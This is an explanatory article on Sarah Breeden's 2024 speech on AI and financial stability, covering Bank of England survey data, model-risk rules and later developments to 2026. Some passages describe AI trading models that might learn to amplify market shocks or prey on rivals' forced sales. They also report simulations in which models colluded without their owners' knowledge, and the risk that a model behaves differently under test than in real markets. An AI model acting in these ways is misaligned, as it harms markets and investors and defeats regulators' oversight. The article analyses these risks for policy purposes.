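# Sarah Breeden's 2024 speech on artificial intelligence and financial stability

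## What was the speech, and what did it say about how financial firms use AI?

*Engaging with the machine* is a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) and financial stability by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability. She gave it in Hong Kong on 31 October 2024, at a conference on new technologies in finance. The hosts were the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which acts as the territory's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that central banks own and use as a forum. Breeden focused mainly on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data. She asked how its growing use by banks, insurers and investors could affect the financial system, and how central banks and regulators should respond.

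Breeden's post gives her a seat on the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank committee that looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) describe its two main powers in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. It can issue binding Directions to the UK's financial regulators in a few areas that Parliament has approved. It can also make Recommendations on any part of the regulators' work, and a regulator that declines one has to explain why. One of the two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), is part of the Bank and supervises around 1,500 banks, insurers and other institutions, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability* page. The other, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is separate from the Bank and regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave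 in markets.

Breeden organised the speech around a distinction that all these bodies use. Microprudential regulation aims to keep each individual firm sound. One example, from the Bank of England's *The financial system FAQs*, is the requirement that a bank hold enough capital, usually shareholders' money, to absorb its losses. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole system stable, including against harm that firms cause together even when each looks sound on its own. Bennett and colleagues give the example of mortgages. In June 2014 the FPC recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new home loans at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. One such loan may be safe for the bank that makes it, but if a great many households have loans of that size, they may all cut their spending in the same downturn and deepen it.

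### The case for preparing early

Breeden expected AI to raise productivity and growth, both in finance and in the wider economy. But she said growth depends on economic stability, so it would be "self-defeating" to let AI undermine that stability. Nobody knew how far or how fast AI would spread, and she wanted rules worked out in advance. Without them, regulators might have to either tolerate a powerful technology that threatened the financial system or block it and lose the growth. She said risks are hard to deal with once a technology has reached a large scale, and in a footnote she cited a news report on how strongly Londoners opposed their transport authority's decision to ban Uber.

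This argument requires only that adoption could outpace rule-making, not that AI will do serious damage. Breeden judged the Bank's existing approach adequate for the time being, even though she saw five features that set AI apart from older models, so she was not asking for new rules immediately. The urgency of preparing depended a good deal on how quickly financial firms were adopting AI, and she had new survey data on this.

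### Earlier surveys and speeches

The Bank and the FCA had asked firms similar questions twice before. The first questionnaire, sent to almost 300 firms in 2019, was the basis of the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services*. Connolly's *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning* reports that 106 firms replied, and that two thirds of those already used machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. In the second survey, reported in the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), 71 of 168 firms replied, and 72% of them were using or developing machine learning. Neither sample was representative of the whole industry. The 2022 respondents were skewed towards larger firms, and no small financial technology company or start-up replied.

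Members of the FPC had also begun to speak about AI in public. In May 2024, Kroszner's *Balancing the productivity opportunities of financial technology and AI* (2024) discussed AI's effect on finance broadly. Two weeks earlier, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) had considered the narrower question of what would happen to markets if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. Jonathan Hall, a former trader, feared that such "deep trading agents" could make markets brittle and highly correlated, or could pursue aims at odds with the public good. He called his analysis a thought experiment and stressed that he saw nothing of the kind in markets at the time.

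Breeden cited Hall's speech, and her warning about trading closely followed his wording. Reuters (2024) quoted him saying that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". She warned of trading models "learning the value of actively amplifying an external shock to market prices". Her warning rests on reasoning about what such models might do, and the survey figures could show only how many firms used them.

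### The survey she previewed

The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The Bank published it on 21 November 2024, three weeks after Breeden had presented its main findings in Hong Kong. Some of its percentages are shares of firms, and others are shares of use cases. A use case is one application of AI inside one firm, such as a fraud filter or a chatbot.

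Of the firms, 75% already used some form of AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. The users included every large UK and international bank, insurer and asset manager that replied. Adoption stood at 95% among insurers and 94% among international banks, but at only 57% in the group that includes exchanges and payment firms. The commonest purposes were fairly routine:

- 41% of firms used AI to improve internal processes
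- 37% used it to defend against cyber-attacks
- 33% used it against fraud
- 26% used it in customer support
- 20% used it against money laundering

Breeden thought some of the most widespread uses, such as internal processes and customer support, posed fairly little risk to financial stability. She was more interested in three uses closer to the core of finance. In credit risk assessment, where a lender judges how likely a borrower is to repay, 16% of firms used AI and a further 19% planned to within three years. For algorithmic trading, in which software places orders in the market, the figures were 11% and 9%, so only a fifth of firms would be using AI to trade even if all those plans went ahead. For capital management, the figures were 4% and 10%.

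Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks, made up 17% of use cases. That figure is more relevant to Breeden's argument than the 75%, because she was speaking chiefly about generative AI. Much of what firms reported was older technology. The most common model type, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which typically makes predictions by adding up many small decision trees. Transformers, the design behind large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, accounted for 10%.

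Firms also rated 62% of their use cases as low in importance to their business and customers, and 16% as high. For foundation models, the figures were 71% and 12%, so the newest kind of AI was spreading mostly in jobs where firms thought a mistake would matter little. The number of uses also varied widely between firms, which a simple count of firms using AI does not show. The median firm reported nine use cases, the median large UK bank 39, and the median large international bank 49.

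Only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, a finding Breeden called "striking". The Bank of England and the FCA attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. Third parties had done most of the work of building or deploying a third of all use cases, up from 17% in 2022. As safeguards, 81% of firms using AI applied at least one method for explaining its outputs, and 84% had made one or more named people accountable for their AI framework. Firms reported all of this themselves, so the 34% figure may be too high.

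### Where the speech and the published survey differ

Most of Breeden's figures match the report that followed, but her 2022 baseline does not. She said adoption had risen from 53% to 75%, an increase of 22 percentage points. The Bank of England gave the 2022 figure as 58%, which makes the increase 17 points. The 2022 headline figure of 72% covered firms "using or developing" machine learning, so it included firms that had not yet put anything into use. Adoption rose on either baseline for use, but the exact size of the increase deserves little weight because 71 firms answered one survey and 118 answered the next.

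The speech and the Bank of England's published figures differ much more on automation. Breeden said that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, with a "roughly 50:50 split" between semi-autonomous systems, where a person steps in at some point, and completely automatic ones. That would mean more than a quarter of all use cases ran without human intervention. The Bank also reported 55% with some automation, but only 2% with fully autonomous decision-making and another 2% with automation using dynamic models. It gave a figure of 24% for semi-autonomous systems, but the report's wording ("24% of those") leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all use cases or of the automated ones, which would be about 13% of the total. On either reading, fully automatic systems made up far less than half of the automated use cases. Breeden used the split to illustrate a worry about decisions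 that no manager could properly answer for, but in the published figures the clearest cases of this were rare.

Her description of the market for models also went slightly beyond the survey data. She said that 44% of the third-party AI models that firms used came from the top three providers, up from 18% in 2022. But the Bank and the FCA had asked each firm to list its top three providers, and the 44% was the leading three's share of all the providers named. A firm running fifty systems on one company's model and a firm running a single system on it could each name that company once. The increase from 18% is evidence that firms were turning to the same few suppliers, but the 44% does not measure how much of their AI ran on those suppliers' models. By the same method, the top three cloud providers, whose computers firms rent, made up 73% of the cloud providers named, and the top three data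 providers made up 33% of the data providers named.

### The picture in 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA published a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Participation was voluntary, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), written while the survey was still open. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 respondents, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire.

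| Measure | Share of | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Firms | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party implementations | Use cases or systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party implementations among the most important systems | Systems that firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Operations and IT | Use cases or systems | 22% | about 31% |
| Three largest cloud providers | Providers named (2024); cloud and computing relationships reported (2026) | 73% | 79% |

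The regulators cautioned against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, two years after Breeden described the industry as being in the early stages of adopting it. The closest figure from 2024 is 17% for foundation models, a category that overlaps with generative AI but does not match it, so the two figures show that the share rose, but not how quickly.

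The 2026 questionnaire also covered agentic AI, or AI agents, which are systems that carry out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. 80% of firms used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% of firms, or about two, had agents that could start and finish tasks with limited human involvement. This figure is not comparable with the 2% that the Bank reported for fully autonomous decision-making in 2024, which was a share of use cases rather than firms.

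Firms still hold back most in trading. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year, even counting planned systems. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

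Firms don't appear to understand the AI they buy any better than they did when Breeden spoke. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' safety assurances. The 24% isn't directly comparable with the 34% from 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, including in-house models. But third-party systems now make up more than half of those that firms consider most important. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of the systems themselves.

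## Which risks did she see for single firms and for the whole system?

Breeden described five features that she thought set AI apart from older models, and she linked each to a possible harm. One was that AI models can be dynamic, meaning that the way they turn inputs into outputs changes as they learn from new data, so they can drift from their original purpose. She warned that a trading model built to make money might therefore learn to make price shocks worse or to collude with another model.

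People also often can't explain why an AI model gave a particular answer. Breeden asked how a bank could check a model that classed sub-prime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit histories) as low-risk. The model might have found a real pattern that older methods missed, or it might be wrong. This is harder to settle because foundation models learn from so many large datasets that nobody can readily check them all for errors or bias.

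A bad mortgage model does much more damage if many banks use it. Breeden expected firms to converge on a few common models, because the expertise, computing power and data needed to build one are expensive. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published *Financial Stability in Focus*, the assessment of AI that she had promised in the speech. The committee compared the danger of shared models with the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms mispriced the same risks together. But it was less sure than Breeden that the market would narrow to a few suppliers, since open-source models are widely available.

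The last feature of AI she discussed was autonomy. AI could make decisions without a senior manager who understands the reasons for them and is responsible for the results. She accepted that human decisions can be opaque too, but a firm or regulator can hold a person to account.

### Do the models keep learning?

The claim that AI models change as they learn is true of only some models. Training a machine-learning model sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some systems keep adjusting their parameters while in use. For example, a trading program that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can revise its estimate of what each action is worth after every profit or loss. In other systems, the parameters stay fixed after training. A large language model can answer a million questions with the same parameters, until someone retrains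 it or its maker releases a new version.

Firms mostly use fixed models. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, automated decisions using dynamic models accounted for only 2% of use cases. The Bank also found that lenders and trading firms relied on established techniques such as decision trees, and that generative models often came already trained from outside suppliers. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes trial-and-error learning as already common in algorithmic trading, so the kind of model Breeden had in mind does exist. But a firm can train such a program in a simulation and freeze it before it trades with real money.

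Fixed parameters are only partly reassuring. A supplier can replace one version of a model with another, and a language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, which for a trading system could include recent prices and its own past results. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that some advanced language models changed strategy in a simulated market in response to other traders' behaviour, with no change to their parameters. Breeden's description fitted few of the systems firms were running in 2024, but a model can cause the harm she described without updating its parameters.

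### Shared suppliers, cyber-attacks and compensation claims

Breeden argued that AI could endanger the financial system even if every firm managed its own models well. The simplest case is the failure of a shared supplier. Several banks might run fraud checks or payments on one company's model, or on different models that all depend on the same cloud provider. If that supplier fails and the banks can't switch quickly, they all lose the service at once. The Bank of England pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the cyber-security company CrowdStrike caused computer failures worldwide and temporarily interrupted some important banking and payment services.

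Breeden said AI could also help attackers, for example through deepfakes, convincing fake images, voices or videos that can make a fraudulent message more persuasive. By 2026 the FPC was more concerned about AI that finds and exploits flaws in software. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that took a human expert around 12 hours. The Institute's tests had no active defenders, so they don't show that AI can reliably break into a well-guarded bank.

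The FPC saw a danger even if defenders stay ahead of attackers, because banks and their suppliers will have to install many more software fixes, much faster, and a rushed fix can itself cause an outage. The browser maker Mozilla used AI to help find flaws and fixed 423 bugs in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. Breeden had not mentioned this danger in 2024. It also worsens the problem of shared suppliers, because an attack on one small software company, or an emergency shutdown there, could disrupt many banks that had defended themselves well.

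Breeden also asked about a legal risk. If AI systems at many firms decided for several years who got a loan or an insurance payout, and a court then ruled those decisions unlawful, the firms would owe compensation to a great many customers at once. She gave no estimate of the cost. The Bank of England later added that it could be hard to establish who is liable for a decision made by an AI model.

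### Crowded trades and forced selling

Her most detailed warning was about trading. If many investors use the same models, they may buy the same assets, creating a crowded trade. This is more dangerous if they have bought with borrowed money, because a fall in price then forces them to sell, which pushes the price down further and forces more sales.

Breeden gave no figures for this spiral, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Ten funds each hold £100 of the same bond, bought with £10 of their own money (equity) and £90 of borrowing. Each fund keeps its assets at 10 times its equity, a ratio known as leverage. The bond's price falls by 2%, which leaves each fund with £98 of assets and, since it still owes £90, £8 of equity. At a leverage of 10, £8 of equity supports only £80 of assets, so each fund sells £18 of bonds. If every £100 of sales lowers the price by 1%, the funds' combined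 sales of £180 lower it by a further 1.8% and force another round of sales.

| Fall in price | Ten funds | Two funds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 2% | 2% |
| After the first forced sales | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| After the second forced sales | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Total once selling stops | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Each fund behaves the same way in both columns, and its risk manager would see nothing unusual about the position. The difference comes entirely from how many others hold the same bond. The example leaves out buyers who might step in when the bond becomes cheap, which would shorten the spiral.

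Something similar happened in early 2026 after war broke out in the Middle East. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), some hedge funds unwound positions they held in common. Hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds fell by 21%, or £19 billion, and their selling amplified the rise in bond yields, though the market kept working. Forced selling can happen without AI, so Breeden's argument depends on whether AI would make investors' positions more alike than they already are.

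### Models that exploit rivals or collude

Breeden also thought that AI trading models might deliberately make such a spiral worse. In the example, a model that could predict the £180 of forced sales would sell first and buy back after the price had dropped. Its selling would deepen the initial fall and increase the amount the ten funds had to sell, so the firm that owned the model would profit at everyone else's expense.

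Saxena and colleagues' market offers some indirect evidence. Six traders forecast the price of one asset over 50 rounds, and higher forecasts push the actual price up. The asset's dividends and the interest rate imply a value of 60. The researchers tested 15 language models as traders. Some kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets with a mix of models, bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the traders were prone to them. Some advanced models began to follow price trends when the others did, which could raise both their own earnings and the market's volatility. However, the traders earned money by forecasting accurately and could not attack a rival's position, so the experiment shows models adapting to other traders but does not show the predatory selling that Breeden feared.

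The evidence on collusion is more direct. Dou, Goldstein and Ji ran simulated markets in which reinforcement-learning programs traded with one another. According to Hansen and Lee's summary in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they could have under competition. Programs can do this without exchanging messages, because each can learn by trial and error to hold back if trading aggressively today provokes a response that lowers profits tomorrow. Anand and colleagues cite another experiment in which language models learned to collude over prices, so the problem may not be confined to programs that update their own parameters. The Bank of England noted that models might collude without their managers intending it or even knowing.

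### Do AI traders behave alike?

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models follow the crowd. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded a single asset. Each trader received a private signal about the asset's value and could see previous trades. The researchers gave four language models instructions that mirrored the originals and averaged the results. The models traded on their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They set their own signal aside because of what others had done in 0–9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals.

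The models relied too much on their private signals, since other people's trades can carry useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded when it was profitable, though still not readily. A bank would probably tune its models in a similar way. Superficial details also affected the models' decisions, very few of which were rational when red stood for good news and green for bad.

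These results are evidence against traders herding by copying one another, but Breeden was worried about a different kind of herding. Each trader in the experiment had its own signal, whereas ten funds that feed the same news to the same model have no separate signals to rely on. They can all place the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee explicitly left the effects of a "model monoculture" to other researchers.

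Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this second kind. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remainder included reactions to trends and to analysts' opinions. They then measured the correlation between the two models' remainders in each of the 21 pairs. The correlation was higher in pairs with better scores on general ability, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

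Correlation matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a large market and shared ones do not. If σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder, ρ the average correlation between traders and N the number of traders, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of traders, N, grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

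The consequences depended on whether the information the models shared was true. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market over 100 rounds, with one language model at a time trading alongside traders that placed random orders. The larger the language model's share of the market, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

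I put more weight on the direction of these results than on their size. Each of the seven models appears in six of the pairs, so the 21 observations are not independent. The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the models followed instructions.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing an institution's investments with AI agents, recommends the popular remedy of drawing the agents from several foundation models so that they make different mistakes. If capable models from rival companies already react alike, as the finding about suppliers suggests, this will help less than it seems to. The design also recommends mixing in conventional optimisation software, and Ross and colleagues' result gives no reason to doubt that advice.

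Anand and colleagues found much less agreement among language models on a different task. Their AI investors had to decide whether to withdraw money from a fund early, when each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for everyone else. Trial-and-error learners withdrew too often once the fund had some chance of default, because a few bad losses led them to avoid staying even when it was the better choice. Language models avoided this mistake, but when the right decision depended on what others would do, models with identical instructions made different predictions about the others, and the outcome became hard to predict. Language models may therefore react alike to the same news but differ in how they expect other investors to respond.

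All these laboratory markets are much simpler than real ones. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had a single asset, a true value set from outside the market and a simplified supply of buyers and sellers, and that real institutions could amplify or dampen the effects. The experiments also focus on investors' choices, whereas the funds in the forced-selling example have little choice but to sell. Laboratory experiments cannot show how many firms will let AI trade, how similar their instructions and data will be, or how often a person will intervene.

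### How AI could make markets steadier

The Bank of England described two ways AI might reduce the danger of forced selling. Firms could use it to manage risk better, so that fewer of them have too much debt when prices fall. In the example, if the ten funds had kept their leverage at 5 instead of 10, each would have sold £8 of bonds after the first fall instead of £18, and the second fall would have been 0.8% instead of 1.8%. Investment managers could also use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, so fewer investors would hold the same assets.

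Both effects are plausible but not guaranteed. A fund that measures its risks more accurately may decide it can safely borrow more. Portfolios that differ in normal times can still fall together if the models behind them react to a shock in the same way. Hansen and Lee's results support a narrower optimistic claim, that AI advice leads to fewer bubbles because investors copy one another less.

### The FPC's view of the risk in 2026

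In March 2026 the FPC judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". By July it saw a significant increase in cyber and operational risk. The Bank of England called cyber risk the most immediate concern and said some of the other channels were more speculative. Trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work.

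Other authorities shared these concerns. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Andrew Bailey gave the G20 a similar warning in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England and a member of the FPC, so his judgement was hardly independent. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) offers more independent support, since its November foreword links higher operational risk to cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

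The FPC's concern had grown again by November. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published by the Bank of England, it described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to stability and said recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control. It still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But it added that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to respond to a shortage of cash, even if every agent was doing what its owner wanted. Breeden had not discussed this risk in 2024.

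## Did she think the existing rules were enough, and does she still?

In October 2024, Breeden thought the existing rules were enough for the time being. She said the Bank of England was not "yet at the point" where it needed to change its approach to individual firms or to use macroprudential policy against AI. But she said regulators had to keep asking whether this was still true, as models became more powerful and firms used them for more important work.

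Breeden defended technology-agnostic regulation, in which rules set the outcomes firms must achieve, whatever technology they use. For example, a bank has to control its credit losses whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network approves the loans. She argued that such rules focus on what matters to regulators and don't require anyone to foresee how technology will develop. She also thought they had worked "pretty well" so far, because firms had been cautious with AI and many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper had seen no regulatory barriers to using it safely.

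That paper was the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022). The Bank and the FCA summarised the 54 responses in *FS2/23* (2023). Most respondents opposed even a legal definition of AI for finance. They thought it would soon be out of date, would cover too much or too little, and might tempt firms to design systems that fell just outside it.

This is fairly weak evidence that the rules were adequate. If firms see no barriers, the rules are not holding AI back, but they may not be preventing harm. More than 40% of the respondents were banks and industry bodies, which have an interest in avoiding new rules. Firms may have been cautious because early generative AI was unreliable, whatever the rules required.

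The main argument against the technology-agnostic approach is that a rule can depend on a certain kind of technology without naming it. For example, a rule that managers must understand how their firm makes decisions works only if a person can understand the method and it stays the same long enough to study. Breeden said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models", and she described several areas where AI might strain them.

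### Models that change

The most relevant rules are the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023. They took effect on 17 May 2024, only five months before the speech. They are supervisory expectations, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they have "enforcement bite". Under SS1/23, a bank should keep a list of its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have people other than a model's builders check that it works. If a model is hard to explain, the bank can treat it as more complex and check it more thoroughly, but SS1/23 does not ban such models. Breeden wanted regulators to work out what explainability should mean for generative AI.

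Her claim that the rules were not written for evolving models doesn't quite fit SS1/23, which explicitly covers models that can "change autonomously in response to new inputs". A bank should retest such a model when its behaviour has changed materially, even if gradually. Suppose a credit model adjusts itself every week and each time approves 0.2 percentage points more applicants. If the bank ignores changes of less than 1 point, no single week will trigger a new test, but after a year the approval rate will have risen by more than 10 points. In *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft, the PRA said it expected banks to guard against this kind of accumulation. Some respondents had objected that constant retesting might be impractical for algorithmic trading, which is where Breeden was most worried about models changing.

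A larger gap is that SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not apply to foreign banks that operate in the UK through a branch, or to insurers, although 95% of those in the 2024 survey used AI. The PRA originally proposed to include all UK banks, but narrowed the scope while it decided which smaller banks would qualify for a simpler set of rules. Firms outside SS1/23 still have a general duty to manage the risks of their models.

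### Bought-in models and training data

Breeden had stronger grounds for doubt about models that firms buy. Under SS1/23, a bank remains responsible for a model it buys. It should satisfy itself that the model has passed checks as strict as its own, verify that the supplier's data and assumptions suit its purpose, and monitor the results. The bank can do the monitoring without much help, for instance by running a language model on a thousand old loan applications and comparing its output with the repayment records.

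The other checks depend on information the supplier may not want to share. The PRA acknowledged that suppliers don't have to disclose proprietary information, so it asks only that a bank have enough documentation to validate its own use of the model. Respondents to the discussion paper complained that suppliers don't always provide enough information for proper oversight, and some said that even when they do, not every firm has the expertise to assess it.

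In principle, the existing rules could work unchanged, because a bank should not use a model for important work if it cannot validate it. But firms do use third-party implementations for important work, even though they are hard to inspect. They made up 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026.

Training data raises a similar problem. Under SS1/23, the data behind a model should be suitable for its purpose, representative of the bank's customers and free from inappropriate bias, but respondents to the discussion paper pointed out that there was no common standard for data quality. Breeden asked whether regulators could do more to ensure that firms train models on good data, can trace how changes in the data affect a model's behaviour, and know which parts of the data the model depends on most.

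With a small credit model, a bank can answer the last two questions by experiment. It can remove all self-employed borrowers from the data, retrain the model and see which decisions change. It can't do this with a foundation model it has bought, because it has neither the original data nor the computing power to retrain it. A data standard for banks would therefore improve the models they build themselves but do little for the ones they buy, unless suppliers also had to follow it.

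### Which manager is responsible?

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can take action against the manager in charge of that area for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Most respondents to the discussion paper wanted practical guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when firms use AI, though some thought more guidance would only add confusion. Breeden noted that the existing guidance predates widespread autonomous decision-making.

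Suppose a manager approves a lending model after careful tests, the supplier replaces it with a new version, and the new version wrongly rejects thousands of customers. The original tests might count as reasonable steps, or the manager might also have needed a contract requiring the supplier to give notice of changes, or a daily check on rejections. A manager who could be personally punished has good reason to want to know in advance which steps are required.

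The discussion paper also asked whether each firm should make one senior manager responsible for AI. Supporters thought this would encourage accountability and give regulators a single point of contact. Most respondents opposed the idea. Several said AI had too many uses within a firm for one person to answer for, or that existing managers' responsibilities already covered it. Some objected that a special rule for AI would not be technology-neutral.

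The objection about the number of uses is strong, since the median large UK bank reported 39 in 2024. But one person can be responsible for the checks that every model goes through without supervising each model. Under SS1/23, banks should already name a senior manager, probably the chief risk officer, who is accountable for model risk as a whole, while the people who own and use each model stay responsible for it. A dedicated AI manager would therefore add little at these banks and more at insurers and other firms that SS1/23 doesn't cover, though Breeden left the question open.

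### Should regulators supervise the model makers?

The UK already had a legal basis for overseeing some technology suppliers directly. The FPC recommended the critical third party regime in 2021, and Parliament created it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose services are important to several financial firms and hard to replace quickly, and the financial regulators then oversee that supplier. Breeden said the regime "came into force last year", which was true of the legal powers, but the regulators didn't publish the final rules for suppliers until November 2024, just after her speech. Those rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

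Breeden thought this regime left a gap, because it is meant to prevent failures and disruption at a supplier that many firms depend on. If ten banks used one company's model to assess mortgages, the model could consistently underestimate how many borrowers would default without ever going offline. The company would have caused no disruption, and each bank would still be responsible for checking a model that it couldn't properly inspect. Breeden therefore suggested that some requirements might eventually have to apply to model providers directly, particularly if firms came to rely on AI for trading or for assessing their main risks. This would extend the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the firms and activities that financial regulators oversee.

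The main advantage would be that a regulator could inspect a model once, with full access, instead of leaving dozens of banks to inspect it without that access. But the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know how each bank will use it, and a model that is harmless for drafting emails could be dangerous for setting credit limits. Banks might also assume a regulated model is safe and check it less carefully. The largest model makers serve many industries and countries, and Breeden accepted that governments would have to decide how to handle AI across the whole economy.

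She did not specify what the requirements would be. The least intrusive option would be a duty to tell banks about a model's training data, test results and updates. This would address the problem she described without making a financial regulator approve each model.

### Stress tests for trading models

In an ordinary stress test, regulators choose a severe shock, such as a deep recession, and estimate how much each bank would lose. Breeden suggested that they could also test how trading models interact. They would first study how each model's orders change when prices or other conditions change, which is called its reaction function. They could then simulate a shock, let the models' orders move the price, feed the new price back to the models and repeat. The forced-selling example in the previous section works the same way, except that its funds all follow one fixed rule. Regulators would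 also check whether the models' objectives might lead them to amplify a shock, and use the results to decide where to intervene.

This proposal suits AI well, because regulators can observe how a model behaves even if nobody can explain why. But the test results could quickly become outdated if a firm retrains or replaces its model. Many trading firms are not banks, so the PRA may not supervise them. A model might also behave differently in a test than in a real market, a problem Breeden mentioned in 2026.

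### Was it right to prepare early?

Breeden's only example of the danger of acting late was the news report about Londoners' opposition to the Uber ban. This is poor evidence because the *Evening Standard* based the report on social media posts, and people who post about a ban are not a representative sample of Londoners. Even if they were, regulators may still be able to make a popular service safer. Uber changed how it operated after the transport authority refused to renew its licence in 2017, and in 2018 a court granted it a 15-month licence with conditions, although the process was slow and contentious.

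The critical third party regime would have been a better example. Three years passed between the FPC's recommendation and the final rules, and by then the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. Rules for model providers could take just as long, so there is good reason to start thinking about them before they are needed.

Writing rules too early is also risky. Detailed rules on AI and cyber-attacks written in 2024 might have concentrated on deepfakes and missed the software flaws that worried Breeden most by 2026. This supports her decision in 2024 to start a consortium of firms and AI experts, promise an assessment by the FPC and leave the rules unchanged. But none of this required firms to do anything differently.

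### What changed in the Sintra speech

Breeden returned to the subject on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) focused on agentic AI and was more urgent in tone than the 2024 speech.

| Subject | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most pressing risk | No ranking; cyber-attacks were one risk among several | Cyber-attacks |
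| Technology-agnostic rules | Adequate for now, but regulators must keep asking | Regulators must keep asking |
| Human approval of AI decisions | Regulators should consider where it is needed | Unlikely to be realistic for every action |
| AI in trading | Possible stress tests | Simulations, and possibly market-wide limits or kill switches |
| Direct requirements for model providers | Possible in future | Not mentioned |
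| AI agents that make payments | Not mentioned | Rules needed on consent, disputes and liability |

In 2024 she said that the rules did not need to change yet. She did not repeat this in Sintra, but she didn't say that the rules had failed either. Her main criticism was almost the same as before, that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements. She did not mention model providers, but this may not mean much, as the speech was short and covered a lot of ground.

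Her view of human oversight changed more clearly. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI system's actions before they take effect. If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take 83 hours of work a day, which requires more than ten full-time staff. Thirty seconds is also hardly enough to spot a subtle mistake. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) had reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important. A manager could be accountable for setting limits on agents and stopping them when they go wrong, without approving each action. That makes the unanswered question about "reasonable steps" more important than it was in 2024.

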